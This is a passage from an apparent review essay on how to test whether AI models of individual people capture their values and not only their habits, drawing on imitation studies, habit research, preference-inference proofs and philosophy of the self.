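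*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation on a far larger scale, but without friends as judges. It used replies from Chinese microblogs, messages from Telegram and lines spoken by characters in novels. A language model read some of a person's earlier writing and chose that person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, but its accuracy ranged from 90% for the novels to 54% for the microblogs. The microblog figure is probably the better guide to how well models recognise real people, because the wrong options there came from other real users. For the novels, language models wrote the wrong options, and the tested models may have been trained on the books.

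Writing a reply was harder for the models than choosing one. GPT-5 judged each written reply alongside three wrong options, picking the one most like the person's own reply. It picked the best model's reply 48.5% of the time. That model was also a version of GPT-5, so the judge may have favoured writing like its own.

Du and colleagues also sorted the test items by the skills they required. Models did best at matching vocabulary and keeping opinions consistent, and worst at tone and recalling details about the person. Imitating someone's manner therefore takes several skills, and a model may pick up Ruth's vocabulary more easily than her dry tone.

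For its "human baseline", the study had three annotators answer 50 of the microblog questions. Their majority vote was right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5, a difference of only three questions. The annotators had never met the people whose replies they were judging, so friends might have done much better.

### The Personal Imitation Game

A model may fail to fool friends because the task is hard for anyone. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore included human impersonators in their Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats with two hidden players, the target and someone pretending to be the target, and has ten minutes to decide which is which. All three know each other. The players have to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper's roof, to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?"

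Ten groups of three friends first played without any AI, taking turns in each role. The judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, a result chance could easily produce. They were fairly confident even when wrong, averaging 72% compared with 86% when right. Knowing someone well helps an impersonator as well as a judge, and in the closest group of friends the judge was wrong in all three rounds.

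In interviews after the game, most groups mentioned word choice, typing habits such as emojis and typos, and signs of being organised or outgoing. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. This is a problem for using the game to measure fidelity, because the human impersonators won 13 of the 30 rounds even though they had their own values rather than the target's.

Wellyanto then became the target. The model of him was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, with a prompt that included his personality scores, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part in pairs, without knowing that an AI was playing.

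In the opening round, one friend judged while another competed against the model by impersonating Wellyanto. The judge chose the model as the real Wellyanto in 7 of 10 games. In the final round, each friend judged a game between the model and Wellyanto himself, and 13 of 20 chose Wellyanto. Only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

### How many rounds would settle it?

These results suggest that the model imitated Wellyanto better than a friend did but was less convincing than the real Wellyanto, though the samples are too small to establish either. Tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 in 34% of sets of ten, and at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 in 26% of sets of twenty. With 13 correct choices out of 20, friends' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

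A standard formula gives the approximate number of rounds a larger study would need:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here p is how often friends would choose correctly in the long run. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference if there is one.

| How often friends are right in the long run | Rounds needed |
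|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

If friends really choose Wellyanto 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to show it, more than four times as many as he played. About 47 rounds would be enough if judges really prefer the model to a human impersonator 70% of the time.

Showing that friends can't tell the model from the person would take even more rounds. Failing to find a difference in 20 rounds isn't evidence that there is none. A researcher would need about 385 rounds to estimate the friends' success rate to within five percentage points.

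Few people have 85 friends who know them well. Friends could play several times, but they would learn how to spot the model, and their choices would no longer be independent. A researcher could instead build models of nine people and recruit ten friends of each. That would show how well the method works in general, but not whether Ruth's daughter can trust the model of Ruth.

The study has other weaknesses that more rounds wouldn't fix. The friends had always read the model's messages in the opening round before they began the final one. Wellyanto had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy of the model handled each. He also designed the study, built the system and chose the judges from among his friends.

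### Would the model like the same people?

A model could sound right to friends and still judge the world differently from the person it represents. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, using recorded video calls between strangers. After each call, both people had rated how much they liked their partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers built "twins" of 710 people from their questionnaire answers and excerpts from their other calls. They had the twins of 355 pairs talk to each other and compared the results with the real people's ratings.

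A language model rated the simulated conversations, and its average rating for each pair correlated at 0.28 with the real pair's average rating. The correlation was 0.32 when the same model read the real conversations, so the simulation lost little of the useful information. A statistical method that used only both people's questionnaires reached 0.24.

The twins were much less useful for predicting how one person felt about the other. In 223 pairs, one person had liked the other more than they were liked in return. The twins' ratings correctly predicted which person this was in only 53–54% of cases, which could be chance. The twins also gave partners lower ratings than real people did, averaging about 4.4 rather than 6.0.

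When the researchers gave a twin its target's average rating of past partners, the twin gave higher ratings but relied too heavily on that average. When they gave it someone else's average instead, its ratings no longer had any clear relationship with the target's. A small statistical model did better by learning from other people's calls how to combine a twin's impressions with its target's past ratings.

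Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins sound more like their targets by fine-tuning the language model and adjusting its internal activity. A test planned in advance found no benefit, and in a later exploratory round the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.09. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of conversations, compared with 6% for ordinary twins. Such repetition is a poor imitation of anyone's speech, so the lower correlation doesn't show that a good imitation would do harm. But the ordinary twins held useful conversations without copying their targets' voices, though their judgments of people agreed only slightly with their targets'.

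### What friends notice and what they miss

Friends have years of experience with the target, but they may use only a little of it in a test. Of the seven friends who chose the model over Wellyanto, five said they had relied on writing style. A shared memory can be just as persuasive. One friend correctly chose Wellyanto because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. If a model of Ruth retrieved the name of a hotel where she and her sister once stayed, her sister might be convinced, though the name is no evidence of what Ruth cares about.

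The topic matters as well. Almost everyone wants to save a baby elephant, so the discussion gives the target little chance to show principles that differ from a typical person's. Ruth and a much less honest teacher could make the same plan with cranes and harnesses. A three-minute discussion of pineapple pizza would reveal even less about their principles.

The method's best defence is that friends notice things no questionnaire covers. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that people recognise identity in conversation instead of grading it, and that those closest to the target judge it best. Their interviews give this some support. One friend called the other player incompetent and became suspicious when the player didn't push back, because Wellyanto would have. Another thought the model sounded like him but wasn't as proactive. Others noticed that it used his favourite emojis too often, or said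 "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation when he usually saves it for the end. A survey could record that Wellyanto is assertive and likes emojis but miss when he is assertive and how often he uses them.

The instructions may be partly at fault, because the prompt told the model to stay on topic, which could have discouraged it from arguing. People's explanations of their choices aren't always reliable, so a researcher could check what friends rely on by rewriting the target's and the model's replies in the same plain style. If friends could still pick out the target, they would be recognising what the person says, not just how they say it.

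Which friends take part also matters. An early version of Wellyanto's model that used only messages to his family was polite and reserved, while one that used only messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty. Each might have seemed right to some of the people who knew him. As with other informants, the judges should come from different parts of the target's life, and the researcher should report their choices separately.

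Friends may be able to judge much more than these tests require. Brunet describes five experiments in which people considered moral traits more essential to someone's identity than memories. In another study, of 248 people caring for patients with degenerative brain disease, moral changes did more than memory loss to make a patient seem like a different person. A friend might therefore quickly notice if a model of Ruth were willing to cheat, but only if the conversation gave it an opportunity, and longer tests would provide more of these. As of July 2026, Brunet knew of no study in which judges had talked to a model for weeks or months, long enough to notice that it never held a grudge or changed its mind.

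## Does predicting someone's habits show that a model has their values?

A model of Ruth might correctly predict that she will do the crossword before breakfast and arrive ten minutes early for a train, yet agree to raise the mark of the governor's son when she would refuse. The model could still score highly, because most scores average over whatever behaviour someone has recorded, and most of what people do is routine. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has a person's values, since it may still be wrong about what the person would make sacrifices for.

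### How much of everyday life is habit?

Psychologists have measured how much of people's daily activity is habit. For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they did that activity and whether they usually did it in the same place. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of the activities in a study of 70 students and 43% in a study of 209. The share was much higher for washing and dressing (88%) than for school work (32%). *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) gives a figure of about 45% for samples that include the wider community as well as students.

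The students often thought about something else while doing habitual activities. In the larger study, their thoughts matched what they were doing 44% of the time during habits and 60% of the time during less regular activities. They also rated habits as less important to their personal goals, by 0.72 points on a five-point scale, and as less useful to others for learning who they were.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, found more habit, but they defined it differently. They messaged 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week, and asked to what extent they had started their current activity without thinking, how automatically they were doing it and whether they had intended to do it. Participants had started 65% of activities out of habit and were carrying out 88% habitually. They said 76% of activities matched their intentions,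 so many were both habitual and intended.

These figures describe people's waking hours, but models are tested on a different sample. Ruth doesn't text anyone about brushing her teeth, though ten years of her messages include a lot about trains, shopping and what time to meet. Survey questions are further from habit, since they cover topics like the courts and the death penalty. But people give up nothing by answering a survey, so a model can match a person's answers without being right about what that person would give up. The closest real example is the study by Park's team, in which richer material improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games for real money.

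### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth 100 held-out questions. Ninety-five concern routine matters, such as which train she would catch. In the other five, something she values conflicts with something else she wants. For example, one asks whether she would do an old friend a favour by signing as a witness to a signature she never saw. The researcher tests two models.

| | Routine questions right | Conflict questions right | Score if all questions count equally | Score if each conflict question counts ten times |
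|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 65.9% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 80.5% | 83.4% |

With equal weights, Model A wins by six points, although it is wrong about four of the five conflicts. If each conflict question counts w times as much as a routine one, the formula is

score = (95 × share of routine right + 5 × w × share of conflicts right) / (95 + 5 × w)

When w is 10, Model B wins by more than 17 points. The two models tie when w is about 2.7, which gives the conflict questions an eighth of the total weight. So anyone who thinks a question about honesty matters three times as much as one about trains should prefer Model B.

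Heavy weights make the score less reliable, because one lucky guess on a conflict question counts as much as ten correct answers about trains. If the model's errors are independent, the typical chance error in Model A's score rises from about 3 points to about 6.5. Asking more conflict questions is safer than weighting a few heavily. The researcher can also report the two kinds of accuracy separately, but anyone choosing between the models still has to decide how much each matters.

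### Who may set the weights?

Weighting every question equally makes a topic count in proportion to the number of questions about it. This tends to favor topics that are easy to ask about or record, because researchers tend to have more questions about them.

Builders have a conflict of interest in choosing the weights. A company selling Model A could give conflict questions a weight of 2, a rival selling Model B could give them a weight of 3, and both choices would sound reasonable. An independent researcher should therefore fix the weights in advance, as with the choice of criterion. In some cases, the intended use settles which model is better. If a model only books Ruth's trains, her habits are nearly all that matters, so Model A is the better choice.

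If the claim is that a model has Ruth's values, she is the natural person to say what matters most to her. But she might answer carelessly, or give whatever answer makes her look good. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest a standard that could help. They write D for the choice someone actually makes and D* for the choice that person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The difference is the person's error:

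error = D − D*

Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose with almost no error. Those who nudge people, for example by enrolling them in a pension unless they object, assume that everyone errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for errors that vary between people without assuming that everyone wants the same thing. To check whether people have reached their considered judgment, they propose giving some of them more information and suggestions. People who have reached it should be less likely to change their choices.

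A researcher could test Ruth's weights in the same way, by showing her difficult cases and arguments against her first answer, then asking again. If she still thinks honesty matters far more than crosswords, the researcher has more reason to trust her weights. A stubborn person would also pass, so the test is more useful for finding careless answers than for confirming that an answer is thoughtful.

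### Training a model on the score

The problem gets worse if a builder also uses the score to improve the model. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. In the example, there are 19 times as many routine questions as conflict questions, so one percentage point of accuracy on routine questions affects the total as much as 19 points on conflict questions. A builder who keeps whichever version scores highest will accept any change that raises routine accuracy by one point and lowers conflict accuracy by less than 19 points.

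Such a trade can easily arise because Ruth's messages are full of small favours. She agrees to give lifts, babysit and lend books, so a model can improve its routine score by learning that she says yes to most requests. A model that has learned this will also agree to sign as a witness to the signature she never saw.

This trade-off isn't always necessary. A model with enough evidence could learn that Ruth agrees to favours unless they involve a lie. Conflicts also account for 4 of Model A's 13.5 expected errors, so a builder could reduce that total by fixing those errors. The danger is greatest when the training material contains no conflicts, because the model then has no examples to correct the lesson that Ruth always says yes.

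*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a related problem on social media. It models each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a considered self. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. When it isn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. The platform aims to make users happy, but it can only see how long they stay, and it treats that as a sign of what they want.

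To see what can go wrong, suppose (with invented numbers) that the considered self enjoys ten items per visit, each worth 1.5 units, and that every item takes time worth 1 unit.

| Extra items viewed on impulse | Length of visit | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 items | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| 4 | 14 items | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| 9 | 19 items | 15 − 19 = −4 |

As the platform makes its content more tempting, visits get longer and leave the user worse off. A user who foresees being worse off will stop visiting, even though the platform's measure had been improving until then. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this depends on the content. When an item appeals to both selves, longer visits can be a sign of happier users.

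### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Ten more years of messages about trains would still lack what Funder calls relevance if none of them tested Ruth's honesty. Even a record of every kind of choice can mislead, because it shows what people did but not whether they wanted to do it.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) describe an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has always bought small bags to limit how many they eat. The pantry detects how quickly the bags run out and starts ordering large ones. It predicts what the owner will eat extremely well, and more observation would improve its predictions further, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. To infer what someone wants from what they do, a system needs a theory of how the two are related, just as a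 submarine crew needs physics to convert sonar echoes into distances.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook that found signs of this problem. Facebook's Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for each user's interest in the content. Yet users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race. The researchers did not find the same bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users consider more deliberately. The Feed had apparently learned from quick, automatic reactions that its users did not endorse. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that such failures are general, because algorithms learn preferences from behaviour that psychological biases also influence.

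According to *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, studies of diet and exercise support the idea that people tend to follow their habits when these conflict with their intentions. In those cases, a model can predict the behaviour correctly, but anyone who infers a preference from that behaviour will be wrong about what the person intended.

*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* proposes trusting an inference about something hidden, such as a person's values, only if it leads to good predictions in a wide variety of situations beyond the one that supplied the training data. For Ruth, that would mean checking whether the commitment to honesty a model attributes to her also predicts how she fills in tax forms, plays board games and responds to a friend's bad poetry.

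### Can behaviour alone reveal values?

Some researchers doubt that any amount of behaviour would be enough to reveal a person's values. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that the student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumed the student cared mostly about immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. A machine trying to help might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

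Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a proof. They describe a person with two parts. A reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is everything that turns those values into action, including good reasoning, bias and error. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

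p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two. These accounts of Ruth all fit everything she does:

| What Ruth values | How she turns values into action |
|---|---|
| Honesty, among other things | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite | By reliably choosing what serves her values worst |
| Nothing | By following fixed rules that ignore values |
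| Doing exactly what she does | By always taking the most rewarding action available |

Watching her for longer can't rule any of these out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the explanations in which Ruth values nothing, or values doing exactly what she does, are among the simplest, since they do little more than describe her behaviour. The explanation that reverses her values is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, or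 beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving reasonably.

Part of this argument is open to challenge, because Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for thinking the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, and they call this a conjecture. Ruth's behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so a complicated account of her values and mistakes could still be the shortest one that works. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, a conclusion many would reject. But the objection doesn't rule out the account that reverses her values, which is still about as simple as the sensible one.

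A more practical reply is that people infer each other's values all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Ruth's friends, for example, assume that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants and usually sincere about her reasons. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions. These assumptions aren't perfectly reliable, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about why people act differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

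Shah and colleagues tested whether a few modest assumptions would be enough to infer a person's goals from their behavior. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and that either the person is close to rational or the observer already knows the person's goals in some tasks. In simulations of agents moving around a grid, learning an agent's biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network they used to represent the agent's planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

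*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the specific ways people are irrational reveal something about what they want, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. For example, the owner who buys only small bags of Doritos would have no reason to do so without some wish to eat less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together. A few actions were often not enough to identify a single set of preferences, but the method could still capture the range of explanations that people gave.

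Knowing the type of bias may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people whose preferences change as rewards get closer. In their example, joining a gym costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30. The person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. The plan to join and exercise is therefore worth

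−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of people who discount the future in this way generally leaves too much open for an observer to work out what the best course of action for them would be. Economists have a similar problem. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a review which warns that many different models of how people choose can explain the same choices.

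How much these results matter depends on what the model is for. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is no obstacle if a model only has to imitate Ruth. A model that matched her behaviour in every situation would refuse to raise the mark because she would, whatever the correct account of her values. The proof matters when a model has to act on her behalf, because the builder then has to decide which of her tendencies to serve and which to treat as mistakes. Real imitations can still fail because they learn from a small part of what Ruth would do, and many patterns of behaviour fit that part but differ on cases nobody recorded.

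### Which desires are a person's own?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences a person has on reflection as their actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and philosophers have long argued about how to justify it.

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt distinguished a desire for something from a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives the example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave a drug, but doesn't want to take it. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, but wants not to act on the craving. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, he lacks free will because his will is not the one he wants to have. A "wanton" has no second-order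 volitions and doesn't care which desire he acts on.

An unwilling addict and a wanton could take the same drug at the same times for years. A model that predicted every dose would score perfectly on both, yet on Frankfurt's account it would miss the most important difference between them.

A second-order desire is still only a desire, however, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the craving. If its authority depends on a third-order desire, that desire's authority will depend on a fourth. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) therefore distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means judging it worth having or doing. A losing squash player may badly want to hit the opponent with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so.

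Among later "deep-self" theorists, Michael Bratman emphasises long-term plans and policies, including policies about which considerations to give weight to. Chandra Sripada emphasises what people care about, meaning lasting attachments that affect their emotions, attention and motives. Ruth's refusal to change the mark fits all of these accounts. She wanted the promotion but did not want that desire to decide the matter, she judged that changing the mark was wrong, she had a policy of marking honestly, and she cared about honest marking enough to accept a personal loss.

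The accounts can also disagree. Suppose Ruth thinks she ought to forgive her brother for an old quarrel but hasn't spoken to him for twenty years. On Watson's account, that judgment expresses what she values. A theory based on caring might treat her resentment as part of her deep self too, if it has shaped her feelings all that time. A correct prediction that she will ignore his next birthday doesn't show which view is right, but if the model writes letters for her, its builder has to choose between them.

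A person's deepest commitments can be bad. Susan Wolf imagined a dictator's son, JoJo, who grows up admiring his father's cruelty and fully endorses his own. She used the case to question whether acting from one's deep self is enough for moral responsibility. A faithful model of JoJo would also be cruel, and making it kind would make it less faithful.

### Do people identify others by their morals?

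In the experiments that Brunet describes, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how much a person would become someone else after various changes, for instance if a drug altered one part of the mind. Participants treated moral traits as more central to a person's identity than memories, and much more central than perception.

One study compared carers' reports of how much patients' identities had changed in three degenerative diseases. Carers reported the most change for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, less for Alzheimer's disease, and the least for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

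These findings support giving moral conflicts extra weight if the model is for people who knew the target. They show that people tend to see morality as the core of a person, not that it is. Some people's deepest commitment is to music or mathematics. Judges may also confuse what is deep with what they approve of. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to say a change had revealed someone's true self when they considered the change an improvement. Friends who think this way might prefer a model slightly nicer than the target.

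### In defence of habits

Habits may be better evidence of values than the argument allows. A record of paying bills on time, for example, may be better evidence of integrity than a speech about it, because what people say about their commitments may be self-flattery. Almost anyone will tell a researcher that they would refuse to falsify a mark, but some would do it as soon as a head teacher asked. If Ruth's five conflict answers in the example are boasts, Model A's low score on them might mean that it predicted what she would actually do. Counting those answers ten times would then increase an undeserved penalty.

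This is a good objection to using professed commitments as the criterion, and it also applies to habits that people perform for an audience, such as posting about charity every Christmas. It is a weak objection to using Ruth's actual refusal, because she lost a promotion over it.

People may also act out of habit on values they chose long ago. In *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, Rebar (2025) reports that people had intended 67% of the actions they started or performed out of habit, and argues that people wouldn't keep repeating actions that served no purpose. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* defines a habit by how regularly someone does something when they can, so attending mass every Christmas Eve is as much a habit as always switching off the lights. For some people, attending that mass expresses the most important commitment of their lives. Ruth had marked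 honestly for decades before the head teacher's request, and she may have refused it without deliberating.

A researcher can't separate habits from commitments by asking how often someone does a thing or how much they think about it. The students in Wood's study rated their habits as less important to their goals, but those ratings were averaged over activities that included showering and watching television, and the students could have been wrong about what their habits revealed. Predicting a habit doesn't show that a model has captured the value behind it. Two people may attend the same mass every year, one out of faith and the other because lunch with the family follows. A model could predict both people's attendance perfectly without knowing their reasons, but it might fail if the family moved lunch to another day.

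The most philosophical defence is that a person is nothing more than their dispositions. On this view, a model that shared all of Ruth's tendencies to act, think and feel would leave nothing out. This is a good reply to the objection that a perfect match would still miss her "true self". It also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's proof less troubling, since there may be no fact beyond her dispositions about which account of her values is correct.

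But it doesn't justify relying on a score that comes mostly from routine. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including ones that rarely or never occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Ruth was disposed to refuse the head teacher for years before he asked, though nothing she did on an ordinary weekday showed it. If a person is the sum of their dispositions, a faithful model has to match the ones that rarely show too, and testing it on another hundred ordinary weekdays would not reveal whether it does.

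## Which tests reach a person's deeper commitments?

To test a disposition that rarely shows, a researcher has to find or create circumstances that bring it out. The researcher can't offer Ruth another promotion to see whether she would give it up again. The available tests therefore rely on imagined cases, low-stakes choices and decisions she has already made, and each can give misleading results.

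### Changing what an action achieves

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then gave the rats the same food with an injection that made them ill, and let them press the lever again without delivering any food. Rats with little training pressed much less than before, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing, which suggests that they were acting out of habit and not for the food. Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation.

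David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues found something similar in people when they gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate about the same amount whether it was fresh or stale. In a meeting room, where nothing triggered the habit, they ate less when it was stale.

The same logic can help separate Ruth's habits from her commitments.

| Change | If Ruth marks honestly out of habit | If she is committed to honest marking |
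|---|---|---|
| The mark is for a practice paper that she will throw away | She marks as strictly as ever | She may not mind being generous |
| She is judging cakes at a village show, and a friend's is second best | Her habit gives her little guidance | She gives the friend second prize |
| An honest mark will cost her a promotion | She may give in once she stops to think | She holds out |

The researcher puts such cases to Ruth and to the model, and checks whether the model's answers change where hers do. The researcher can also test how strong a commitment is by gradually worsening the consequences of keeping it. If Ruth refuses to witness a signature she never saw, she might face an awkward evening, lose £500 or lose an old friendship. A model that predicts she would give in to avoid the awkward evening could be right that she values honesty but underestimate how much.

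Ruth may exaggerate her commitments when the losses are only imagined. Exaggerating costs her more when real money is at stake, as in the games Park's team used, but a few dollars may be too little to test a commitment at all. Her answers are more convincing if they match something she has already done.

### Choosing between two things she values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of values helps in choosing which conflicts to test. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the refined version of the theory arranges nineteen values in a circle and groups them into Openness to Change, Self-Enhancement, Conservation and Self-Transcendence. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. When Ruth refused to raise the mark, she put fairness (Self-Transcendence) above ambition (Self-Enhancement). Almost anyone can give a noble answer to a question like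 that. It is harder to choose between loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers, which are neighbours on the circle. If Ruth rates both as very important, we can't predict from her ratings which she would choose.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) studied the values that language models express, but its method for writing dilemmas would also suit a test of Ruth's model. Each scenario is urgent, has clear consequences, rules out compromise and ends with a choice between two options, so a model can't reply that both values matter. The format could also exclude Ruth's most characteristic response, which might be to find her friend another witness, so some questions should let her answer in her own words.

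People may also be unable to decide, and if Ruth would be torn, a faithful model of her should express indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from eight models that were asked repeatedly. Disagreement between people doesn't show that any one of them was in doubt, but the models also rarely expressed indecision when given a way to do so, such as a coin toss.

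Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people won't trade for any amount of money. Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, such as weighing a child's life against a hospital's budget, from tragic ones, such as weighing one child's life against another's. In one of his team's experiments, people thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time over the taboo choice, even if he finally saved the child, but better of one who deliberated for a long time over the tragic choice.

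A researcher can test for a protected value by offering the person increasing sums to violate it. If Ruth refuses £50, £5,000 and £500,000 to change a mark, with the same irritation each time, a model that predicts she would hesitate at £5,000 misrepresents the value. Claims that a value is absolute also need checking, because Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often abandoned them after considering counterexamples, such as a tiny risk of a small harm. Ruth might refuse any sum to change a mark but agree to do it to save a pupil's life.

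### Hiding real decisions

To test the model on decisions like Ruth's refusal to change the mark, a researcher asks Ruth and people from different parts of her life for other occasions when she had a real choice. The researcher then describes each situation as it looked beforehand and removes every trace of the outcome from the model's material, including later messages such as "never did get the promotion, not sorry."

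Most people have made few decisions of this kind, and they may best remember the ones they are proud of. The list should therefore include times when Ruth gave in. Estimating what other people would have done also helps, because a choice that most people would have made reveals little about Ruth.

Records can also misrepresent what someone wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes agreed with the care orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A model that predicts such records well may have learned what hospitals do rather than what patients want. A team planning a tool for resuscitation decisions wrote on a BMJ blog that they weren't sure whether to predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted.

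### If-then patterns

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that much of personality consists of stable patterns of the form "if this happens, she does that". With Jack Wright, they observed how each child at a summer camp responded when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall even though one reacted to teasing and the other to adults' warnings. Many of these patterns were fairly stable over the summer.

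Suppose Ruth is rated from 1 to 5 on how readily she objects to something unfair, and she scores 5 with a head teacher, 4 with a pushy parent, 2 with a friend and 1 with a struggling pupil. A model that predicts 3 for all four gets her average right but misses how she varies from person to person. A model that predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5, in that order, also gets the average right, but it would have her hold back with the head teacher and readily object to the pupil.

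To test for deeper commitments, the researcher puts the same conflict in several settings, varying who has power over whom and who is watching. Each type of situation needs several questions. The researcher could still choose the wrong features to vary. Ruth may care less about whether something happens at school or at home than about whether someone weaker will suffer, so the researcher should ask her and her friends which situations seem alike to them.

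### Changing details that should not matter

If Ruth wouldn't witness the signature for a friend called Margaret, she shouldn't do it for a friend called Jean either. A researcher can change names, the order of the options or the politeness of the request, and see whether the model's answer stays the same. A model that always refuses would pass easily, so the test also needs changes that should matter, such as letting Ruth watch her friend sign. A simple score is

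sensitivity = share of answers that change after relevant edits − share that change after irrelevant edits

Suppose Ruth changes 14 of 20 answers after relevant edits and 1 of 20 after irrelevant ones. Her score is the difference between the two rates, 0.65. A model that changes 10 answers after relevant edits and 8 after irrelevant ones scores 0.10, because it reacts almost as much to wording as to what is at stake. The researcher should also check that the model changes the same answers as Ruth.

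Ruth needs to answer the edited questions herself, because the researcher may be wrong about what matters to her. Ruth might make an exception for Jean without realising she favours her. Ideally, she would answer the questions weeks apart.

### Asking Ruth whether the answer is hers

Ruth can also read the model's answer and its reasons, think them over and say whether she endorses them. This can reveal errors that comparing answers would miss. If the model refuses to witness the signature and gives the reason "I might get caught", Ruth could accept the answer but reject the reason. A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so the researcher should also remove the risk of getting caught from the scenario and see whether the model still refuses.

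Annoni and colleagues think the ideal test is whether a person recognizes their own views in a model's output. But they consider this test unreliable because people set different thresholds for what sounds like them. It also can't be used once the person has died.

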